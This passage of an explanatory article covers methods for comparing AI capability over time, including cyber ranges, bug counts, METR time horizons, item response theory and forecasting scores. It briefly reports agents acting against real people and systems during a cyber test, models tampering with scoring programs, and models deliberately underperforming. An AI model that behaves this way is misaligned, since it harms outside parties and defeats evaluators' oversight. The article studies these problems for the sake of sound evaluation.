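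KEEP's score changed even when the attacker did not. KEEP normally chooses its actions at random, favouring those it rates higher. When it always took the action it rated highest, its score fell from −187 to −552. Scores also varied by chance. An average over 100 simulated attacks had a standard error of about 6 points, and two runs of KEEP that differed only in their random numbers were up to 15 points apart. The top two entries on the challenge's public leaderboard are less than 5 points apart.

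The scoring rules also include a penalty that the challenge's published reward tables omit. A defending program loses a point for each command to restore a machine, even if the simulator discards the command because the program is still busy with its previous action. About 40 points of the apparent 51-point lead come from the difference in how often KEEP and H-MARL Expert issue this command.

Rice and colleagues checked five published comparisons of CAGE 4 results and found that none gave enough information to make its scores comparable. They recommend that every published score come with five disclosures:

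1. the exact program, identified by a digital fingerprint of its file, and whether it is the released version or a retrained one;
2. how it chooses actions, the random seeds, the number of simulated attacks and what the reported spread measures;
3. what earned or lost points, and in which scenario;
4. which attacker it faced;
5. whether counts of actions include commands that the simulator discarded, and how many restore commands the defender sent.

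For a test with language models, the evaluator should add the token budget and the cost. The audit covers only one simulator, whose attackers follow fixed probabilities and do not adapt to the defender. It shows how much a score can depend on the attacker, but not how well KEEP would perform on a real network.

### Networks with no defenders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, keeps the target fixed instead. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model must attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to stealing data from a protected database. AISI groups these steps into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). A second range, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system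 and takes seven steps.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models at equal token budgets. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps of the attack scenario The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Both models attacked the same network, so the difference is an absolute gain in attack capability.

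Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens also increased the number of completed steps by up to 59 percent, so an evaluator who gave newer models more tokens would mistake some of the effect of the extra tokens for progress in the models. The same token budget can cost very different amounts for different models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a run of 100 million tokens at about $85 for Opus 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models. One Opus run therefore costs as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. Those DeepSeek runs might still all fail at the same step, so the evaluator should plot progress against both tokens and cost.

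The first full completions came in 2026. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises AISI's April results, in which Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

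With 10 runs each, the rise from 3 completions to 6 could easily be chance. The number of steps completed is more informative because it includes progress in failed runs, but it can mislead because the steps are not equally hard. The three complete runs in April account for 96 of about 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If one difficult step blocks most runs, a model that learns to pass it may gain ten steps at once, so the evaluator should also report the share of runs that pass each milestone.

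The technology news site The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed the full simulation by July. The Last Ones was therefore close to saturation about three months after the first completion.

In both ranges, the attacker starts with access to a network that nobody is monitoring, so a model loses nothing by setting off alerts. The results show that attackers have improved against weak, unmonitored networks, but not how often today's attackers would succeed against a company with a working security team.

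### A hardened network

AISI has since built a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range's designers did not deliberately include a route to a successful attack. The network also has stronger controls, including automated protection on individual machines. The model has to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the main administrator account in the research part of the network.

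*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly finished The Last Ones, an older range, so its successors could have shown little improvement on that range alone.

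Zero Energy is saturated for the two newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would do about one time in twenty, so its true rate is probably at least that high. Time and cost still separate the two models. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Once every run succeeds, an evaluator can keep measuring progress by lowering the token limit until some runs fail.

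The network was easier to attack than its designers intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models appear to be inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that didn't work in its simulation. The evaluator can correct these faults but must then rerun the older models, because the corrected network is a different target.

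AISI has changed its test conditions too. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* describes how agents with internet access acted against real people and systems during a cyber test. AISI paused its riskiest tests, and by October it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs in real time. A model tested under the new rules may have fewer tools than one tested earlier. Running GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy alongside the newer models avoided one such problem, because the comparison didn't rely on an old score from another range.

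Zero Energy still has no live defenders, so nobody responds to alerts, although a 15-hour run would give a security team plenty of time to notice something. How much this matters depends on how well models avoid detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same challenges. Success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85 to 100 percent, but success at evasion rose only from 51 to 52 percent. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A range without defenders doesn't test evasion, which hardly improved, so its results may exaggerate the progress an attacker would make against a monitored network.

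AISI has separately tested several models on a staging copy of one of its own systems, with the same detection tools as the live version. Every model found flaws worth fixing. An evaluator could turn a copy like this into a frozen defence by saving its detection rules and adding an automated responder that never changes. The evaluator would then run each new model against this defence and record how many steps the model completed before the first alert and before the responder removed it. Results against newer defences would go in a second column of the table.

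### Bug counts in software under repair

Companies often measure progress in security by the number of flaws they find in their own products. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 60 to 70 fixes a month in February and March 2026 and 423 in April. Of the April fixes, 271 were for bugs that Mythos Preview found and Mozilla repaired in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. The remaining 111 bugs were found in about equal numbers by Mythos Preview, other models and older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs.

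The increase in fixes does not mean that AI became 15 times better at finding bugs. Mozilla says the models improved a lot, but it had also built a system that ran many searches at once and checked whether each suspected bug was real, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Fixes for bugs found by older methods and by outsiders alone came to about 78 in April, more than twice the usual monthly total in 2025, so people were probably searching harder or reporting more in general.

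The number of bugs still in the software matters as well. Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old. The first tool able to find such bugs gets the whole backlog, and any later tool has to search what is left. Suppose a program contains 1,000 bugs, nobody adds new ones, and a finder improves every month:

| Month | Bugs at the start | Chance of finding each bug | Bugs found and fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
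| 1 | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| 2 | 600 | 50% | 300 |
| 3 | 300 | 60% | 180 |

The finder's skill rises from 40 to 60 percent while its monthly count falls by more than half. If its skill had stayed at 40 percent, the counts would also have fallen, from 400 to 240 to 144. An evaluator couldn't tell from the counts alone whether the finder had improved. In practice, the easy bugs are usually found first, which makes later counts fall even faster.

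Mozilla's engineers used Opus 4.6 before switching to Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview searched code that no longer contained the bugs Opus 4.6 had found. This lowered Mythos Preview's count, while improvements to the search system raised it. The monthly totals don't show which effect was larger.

Better defences can also reduce the bug count. Mozilla had changed Firefox's design to block one way of escaping from the sandbox, the restricted part of the browser that handles web pages. Its logs later showed many failed attempts by the models to use that route. The change made the browser safer, but its only effect on a bug count would be that fewer bugs were found.

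The evaluator separates the finder's skill from the number of bugs left by saving one release of the software and having every finder search it from scratch with the same budget. If the old finder finds 400 bugs and the new one finds 500, the new finder has done better on the same target.

The overlap between their lists also gives an estimate of how many bugs the release contains. Suppose the new finder's list includes 200 of the old finder's 400 bugs, or half. If it found the same share of all the bugs, its 500 finds are half of the total, so the release contains about 1,000. This assumes that the two finders search independently. If some bugs are easy for both to find, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking animals and catching them again.

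### When a frozen target becomes too familiar

ExploitBench tests models on frozen software. According to the security company MindFort, it contains 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, across 13 released versions of Chrome. A model has to exploit the flaws to run its own code. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent, up from 78.5 percent for its predecessor, according to Alex Goryachev. Google's later repairs to Chrome can't affect this comparison because the test uses the old versions.

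A model may have learned about old flaws during training, from published fixes or explanations of how to exploit them. OpenAI also used a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The drop from the original version may mean that the model had seen material about the older flaws, but the recent flaws could also be harder, or newer versions of Chrome could be better protected.

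An evaluator can test these explanations by running the older model on both sets. If its training ended before anyone published either set and it also does much worse on the recent flaws, familiarity can't explain the drop, so the recent set is probably harder. For the newer model, the evaluator can compare flaws published shortly before its training data ends with flaws published shortly after. A sharp fall at that date would suggest that the model benefited from published information. Real attackers can also use this information against people who haven't updated their browsers, so the score on old flaws still measures the threat to unpatched software. The score on recent flaws is a better guide to what the model can do without a published solution.

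## Putting tasks and models on one difficulty scale

The formula ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − d, which separated attackers from defences, also works when d belongs to a task. A task has a difficulty much as an opponent has a strength, but it does not improve from one year to the next. Replacing opponents with tasks gives the simplest form of item response theory, the statistical method behind many school exams and language tests. The probability that a model with ability θ completes a task of difficulty b is

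p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73 percent of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 88 percent of the time when it is two units higher.

Suppose three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1. On a task of difficulty 0, they succeed 27, 50 and 73 percent of the time. If each model gains one unit, the rates rise to 50, 73 and 88 percent. In a tournament among the three, the same gain would not change the expected results.

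Like the Elo scale, the difficulty scale has no natural zero. But the evaluator can estimate task difficulties once and then hold them fixed, so a gain shared by all models raises their ability estimates.

### Comparing scores from different tests

Suppose a test has 40 tasks, ten each at difficulties −1, 0, 1 and 2. A model with ability 1 should complete 8.8 + 7.3 + 5.0 + 2.7 = 23.8 of them on average, so a model that completes 24 has an ability of about 1. A second model takes only the 20 hardest tasks and completes 8. A model with ability 1 should complete 7.7 of these on average, so the second model's ability is also about 1, even though it completed 40 percent of its tasks and the first model completed 60 percent. *Psychometric Approach*, which documents a set of tests for children, calls this property invariant measurement. It lets children who answer different questions receive comparable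 scores.

The property holds only if the tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model. Otherwise a model's rank depends on the mix of tasks, just as a chatbot's rank depends on the mix of prompts. Evaluators can check whether the order holds by comparing predicted and actual success on each task. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, runs this kind of check on its aviation English test and has found that one scale fits the questions and candidates acceptably well.

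Tests saturate, as panels of frozen opponents do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) tend to saturate within one to three years. On 100 equally difficult tasks, the standard error of a model's estimated ability rises from 0.2 if it completes 50 to 0.6 if it completes 97.

### Linking a new test to an old one

When the old test saturates, the evaluator writes a harder one and keeps some of the old tasks in it as anchors. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a standard reference work, calls this design "nonequivalent groups with anchor test" because the groups taking the two tests may differ in ability.

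Suppose last year's best model completed 77 percent of tasks of average difficulty on the old test, which gives it an ability of 1.2 if the average difficulty is 0. The evaluator fits the new test separately, again setting its average difficulty to 0. This year's best model completes 62 percent of tasks of average difficulty, which gives it an ability of 0.5. Three tasks appear in both tests:

| Anchor task | Difficulty in the old fit | Difficulty in the new fit | Difference |
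|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1.0 | −2.1 | 3.1 |
| Task 2 | 1.5 | −1.4 | 2.9 |
| Task 3 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |

The average difference is 3.0, so the evaluator adds 3.0 to every number from the new fit. This year's best model then has an ability of 3.5 on the old scale, a gain of 2.3 units, and would have completed 97 percent of tasks of average difficulty on the old test. Comparing 77 percent with 62 percent would have suggested that models had got worse.

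The three differences nearly agree, which is a good sign. If someone had published the solution to Task 3, newer models would have found it easier, and its difference might have been 4.5. That would raise the average to 3.5 and make every new ability estimate too high by 0.5. The evaluator should drop an anchor like this. With only three anchors it is hard to tell which one is wrong, so a real test needs more.

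Unlike schools, evaluators of AI models can also give the new test to last year's candidate. In the example, the old model should complete about 14 percent of average tasks on the new test. If it completes 30 percent, either the link is wrong or the test conditions have changed. *PIRLS 2021 Achievement Scaling Methodology* (Bezirhan, Foy and von Davier, 2023) describes how an international reading test linked its paper and computer versions. An evaluator who gives models new tools can solve a similar problem by running some models both with the old tools and with the new ones.

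### Measuring difficulty in human working time

An ability score of 3.5 means little to anyone who does not know the tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

1. Time human experts. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and security, who have about five years of experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an estimate.

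2. Run the model. METR first adjusts the model's tools on a small practice set. It then runs the model six times on each task, with limits on tokens and time, and checks the runs for cheating.

3. Fit a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the length of the task.

4. Read off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50 and 80 percent. These are the model's 50 percent and 80 percent time horizons.

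The curve is the formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and an adjustable slope:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = s × log₂(h/t)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and s is the amount of log-odds that the model loses each time the task doubles in length. Take a model with a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.69:

| Task length | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h |
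|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

A success rate of 80 percent has log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Dividing by the slope of 0.69 gives two, so the 80 percent horizon is two halvings below four hours, or one hour. With twice the slope, it would be two hours. Real models usually have flatter curves than this example. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an early version of METR's original paper, found 80 percent horizons roughly one fifth as long as the 50 percent ones.

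METR fits each model's curve separately, so releasing a stronger model does not change an older model's horizon, although it could change the older model's Elo rating.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. Models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with this horizon has an even chance of success on average across four-hour tasks, but its chances can differ greatly from one task to another. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do a particular dangerous task should therefore test that task.

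### How fast horizons have grown

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50 percent horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours by early 2026.

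METR published its latest results in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for abilities that could speed up AI research. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about one working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months.

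AISI uses the same method for hacking. Its tasks ask a model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Horizons grow 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. Leaving out any single model kept the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

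Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, ran a separate study with ten professional security experts and 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens per task, the 50 percent horizon was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6, according to the study's summary, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 452*. The best recent open-weight model in the study, GLM-5, was 5.7 months behind. These horizons are not comparable with AISI's, which are 80 percent horizons measured with different tasks and token limits. Both studies still found a doubling time of about five months for recent models.

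### Estimating difficulty from the models' own results

Timing experts is expensive, but an evaluator can also estimate difficulty from models' results alone. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this for whole benchmarks. Epoch AI rates a model as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark as more difficult if capable models score badly on it. Each rating depends on the other, but Epoch AI can solve for both at once because different models have been tested on some of the same benchmarks.

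Suppose model A scores 73 percent on benchmark X and 50 percent on Y, while model B scores 73 percent on Y and 50 percent on Z. If all three benchmarks have a slope of 1, a score of 73 percent puts a model one unit above the benchmark, and 50 percent puts the model level with it. So A is level with Y, B is one unit above Y, and Z is level with B. A was not tested on Z, but it is one unit below Z and should score 27 percent. In Epoch's full statistical model the slopes vary, because the same small gain in ability raises scores more on some benchmarks than on others.

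These results determine only the differences between A, B and the benchmarks. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Fixing the first score sets the zero, and fixing the second sets the size of the unit. If A were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and B were GPT-5, one unit of ability would equal 20 points, and a model half a unit above B would score 160.

The index can show a gain shared by every model because the benchmarks stay the same. Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks with Elo-style ratings because it needs scores between 0 and 1, which also excludes most relative scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, found that estimated ability rose roughly linearly over time, even though the calculation uses no dates or data on computing power.

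Epoch refits all the results together whenever new ones arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if its own data have not changed. This hardly matters for a published ranking, but a developer who has set a dangerous-capability threshold at 155 should save the difficulties and slopes from when the threshold was set and use them to score later models. Developers can train models to do well on popular benchmarks, which raises the models' index scores more than their general ability. Epoch sees some evidence that this is more common among open-weight models.

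Epoch AI also publishes a cybersecurity index built from about fifteen benchmarks. Most of them test whether a model can write a working exploit, so the index is a weaker guide to how well models find flaws. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that all the specialised indexes use the same scale as the general one. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as a typical model with 160 overall. The indexes can't be used to compare growth between subjects, because the scaling adjusts each subject's scores to the general level.

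### Errors in the human times

Human completion times are a noisy measure of task length. METR (2026) found that about 80 percent of individual timed attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of estimates were within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but the right correction could be anywhere from nothing to 60 percent.

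The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If METR had overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, models with measured horizons of four and eight hours would really have horizons of two and four hours, and the second would still be twice as long as the first. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested many variations of the analysis and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But a shared error as large as the usual difference between two people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, because an average of successful times leaves out people who would have needed longer.

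This argument fails if the error changes with task length. For example, if METR used better experts for the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they do. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

Equal steps in human time also may not be equal steps in difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If time horizons double unusually fast for a while, the reason could simply be that models are passing through the 2-to-30-minute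 range.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, so nobody can say whether progress is exponential. This is a serious objection to extrapolating a trend line, but it matters much less for a threshold, because the evaluator only needs to tell whether a model is above or below a fixed point.

### Token budgets and missing long tasks

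A horizon also depends on how much computation the model may use. When Lyptus raised the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens to ten million, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a short summary of the study, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed. If so, the increase combines the effects of more tokens and a second attempt.

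The second chance alone could more than double the measured horizon. A model with a 29 percent chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in two independent attempts about half the time. On a curve with a slope of 0.69, the 29 percent point is at tasks 2.4 times as long as the 50 percent point, so a 3.1-hour horizon would become about 7.5 hours with no extra tokens per attempt. The actual effect is probably smaller, because a model that fails a task once often fails it every time. An evaluator can separate the effect of the second chance from that of the extra tokens by rerunning every task at the higher token limit, including those the model passed.

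AISI keeps its token limit low because models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The low limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. It may also understate progress, because newer models benefit more from extra tokens. It would be better to report horizons at several limits, including one that a well-funded attacker could afford.

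Long tasks are scarce because somebody has to spend days completing each one. Only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could not tell from these results where it would begin to fail. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Cotra gives Opus 4.6 a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 12 times the lower, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

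Near the limit of a test, a model's occasional failures on very easy tasks can also distort the fitted curve. The logistic formula can fit those failures only by flattening the curve, which raises the 50 percent horizon and lowers the 80 percent one. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. Giving every model the same slope reduces this problem, and METR found that this version also made the best predictions for tasks left out of the fit.

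When success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in success rate moves the horizon a lot. Clark describes an MIT study in which workers evaluated about 3,000 text-based tasks from their own jobs. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the task length at which the best models succeeded half the time rose from 3–4 hours to a week. By the end of that period, they succeeded on 70 percent of one-hour tasks. If a week is 40 working hours, the log-odds of success fell by only 0.16 with each doubling of task length. On a task of three and a half hours, the success rate would have risen from 50 to about 64 percent. An evaluator should publish both the elevenfold increase in the horizon and the 14-point rise in the success rate, because they describe the same improvement.

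### Leaked tasks, cheating and deliberate failure

METR keeps about 85 percent of its tasks private, so it can check for leaked solutions by comparing results with and without the public tasks. Removing the public tasks changed the 50 percent horizon by no more than about 10 percent for most models, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

This difference suggests a leak, but other evidence points against one. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks that involve making a program perform better, and Opus 4.6 is good at that kind of work elsewhere too. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The result shows how much a few long tasks can change a model's time horizon.

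Models can also behave differently in a test than they would in use. A model can score above its ability by cheating, for example by tampering with the scoring program, or below it by deliberately failing. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR had an AI system read the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that this revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that deliberate failure was unlikely. This check could miss either behavior if the model left its real reasons out of the written reasoning.

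An evaluator can look for deliberate failure by comparing a model's scores on dangerous and harmless tasks that take humans the same amount of time. Suppose an older model passes 50 percent of both kinds, and a newer one passes 75 percent of the harmless tasks but only 30 percent of the dangerous ones. The newer model may be holding back or refusing, or it may really be worse at the dangerous tasks. The evaluator should read its runs on the dangerous tasks before accepting 30 percent as a measure of ability.

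### One number for uneven skills

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear goals, and a program can usually score them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as unrealistic, partly because real work involves other people and tighter limits on resources. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and has found that models do worse on messier ones. It also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons differed greatly between fields.

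METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on programming tasks therefore doesn't mean that a model can do any given week of a researcher's work.

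An average over skills may be the wrong measure of dangerous capabilities. Suppose an attack requires both finding a flaw and avoiding detection. A model with a 20-hour horizon on the first skill and a 20-minute horizon on the second may fail the attack, while a model with a two-hour horizon on both succeeds. The evaluator should publish a separate horizon for each skill the threat requires and also test some complete attacks, as AISI does with its cyber ranges.

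### What to fix and publish before comparing years

1. The tasks: a version number, the number of tasks at each length and in each subject, and which of them are public.

2. The human times: who the experts were, how many attempted each task, how failed attempts count, and which times are estimates.

3. The success rate, and what counts as success. An 80 percent horizon from one year and a 50 percent horizon from another are not comparable.

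4. The model's version, settings and budget, recorded as in the security tests.

5. The curve, the rule for its slope, and the weight of each task. METR gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so 20 near-copies together count as much as 4.5 separate tasks. It also publishes its code. In March 2026 it corrected an error in the fitting that had raised recent horizons by up to 20 percent.

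6. The treatment of cheating. In METR's tests, software and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide how to score them.

7. The longest horizon that the tasks can measure. Above it, the evaluator should report only a lower limit.

8. The link to earlier tests. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Anyone who had compared an old horizon from the smaller set with a new one from the larger set would have mistaken part of that change for progress. The evaluator should rerun several old models on the new tasks and publish their results on both sets.

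## Recovering absolute accuracy from forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments can't reuse their questions. A new chess program can play last year's opponents, and a new model can attack last year's network, but the training data of a forecasting model trained this year may include the outcomes of last year's questions. Organisers therefore write new questions each season, which may be easier or harder than the old ones. Comparing forecasters only with each other removes the effect of difficulty, but it also removes any gain they all share.

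### Scores against the outcome

The Brier score of a forecast is (f − o)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave the event and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they really believe. Some simpler rules reward exaggeration. If forecasters earned the probability they gave to the actual outcome, someone who believed 80 percent would expect 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points for saying so, and 0.80 points for claiming to be certain. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give a short proof that the Brier score avoids this. If the event's true probability is q, the expected score is

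(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster gets the lowest score by choosing f = q, but no choice of f can reduce q(1 − q). Even a forecaster who always knew the true probability would average 0.09 on events with a 10 percent chance and 0.24 on events with a 40 percent chance. Raw accuracy can therefore get much worse from one season to the next without any loss of skill.

The logarithmic score is ln p, where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is also proper. A perfect forecast scores 0 and every other forecast scores below 0, so higher is better. Confident mistakes lower the score heavily. Moving from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong.

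Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains how the forecasting site builds its own scores from ln p. The baseline score compares a forecast with a fixed guess that gives every outcome the same probability. For a yes-or-no question it is

baseline score = 100 × (ln p − ln 0.5) / ln 2

A forecast of 50 percent scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the question:

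peer score = 100 × (own ln p − average ln p of the others)

In the example below, three forecasters all improve by the same factor, each giving the actual outcome 1.2 times as much probability as before.

| Forecaster | p before | Baseline score | Peer score | p after | Baseline score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 68 | 49 | 96% | 94 | 49 |
| B | 60% | 26 | 6 | 72% | 53 | 6 |
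| C | 40% | −32 | −55 | 48% | −6 | −55 |

Every baseline score rises by 26 points, but the peer scores do not change. They add up to zero both times, as they would for any number of forecasters. If N forecasters have logarithmic scores L₁ to L_N with a total of T, forecaster i's peer score is 100 × (N·Lᵢ − T)/(N − 1). Summing N·Lᵢ − T over all N forecasters gives N·T − N·T = 0. If every L rises by the same amount c, N·Lᵢ and T both rise by N·c, so their difference stays the same. The average peer score on a question is therefore zero however good the forecasters are.

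With only two forecasters or teams, the peer score becomes the head-to-head score, 100 × ln(p_A/p_B). If team A scores −20, it typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 percent lower than team B's, for example 49 percent instead of 60 percent.

### Bots against professionals

Since 2024, Metaculus has used the head-to-head score to compare a team of ten professional forecasters with bots, which are programs that gather news and ask language models for forecasts. From April to June 2025, 96 bots answered 348 questions on politics, economics, technology and other subjects. The professionals answered a random sample of these, which left 93 questions for the comparison. The bots had two hours to answer each question, while the professionals had two days and could discuss their forecasts. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

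The organisers chose the bot team using only the 255 questions that the professionals had not answered, so a bot couldn't join the team by being lucky on the questions both groups answered. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring 2026 result, which used 99 shared questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) added the latest result in December.

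| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer interval follows from the reported p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points.

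The bots made no visible progress against the professionals in the first four seasons, but the measurements were too imprecise to rule it out. The bots' score changed by −8.7 points between the first and fourth seasons, with an interval from −22 to +5, which is consistent with a small gain or a large loss. Metaculus notes that the true score could have been about −15 throughout.

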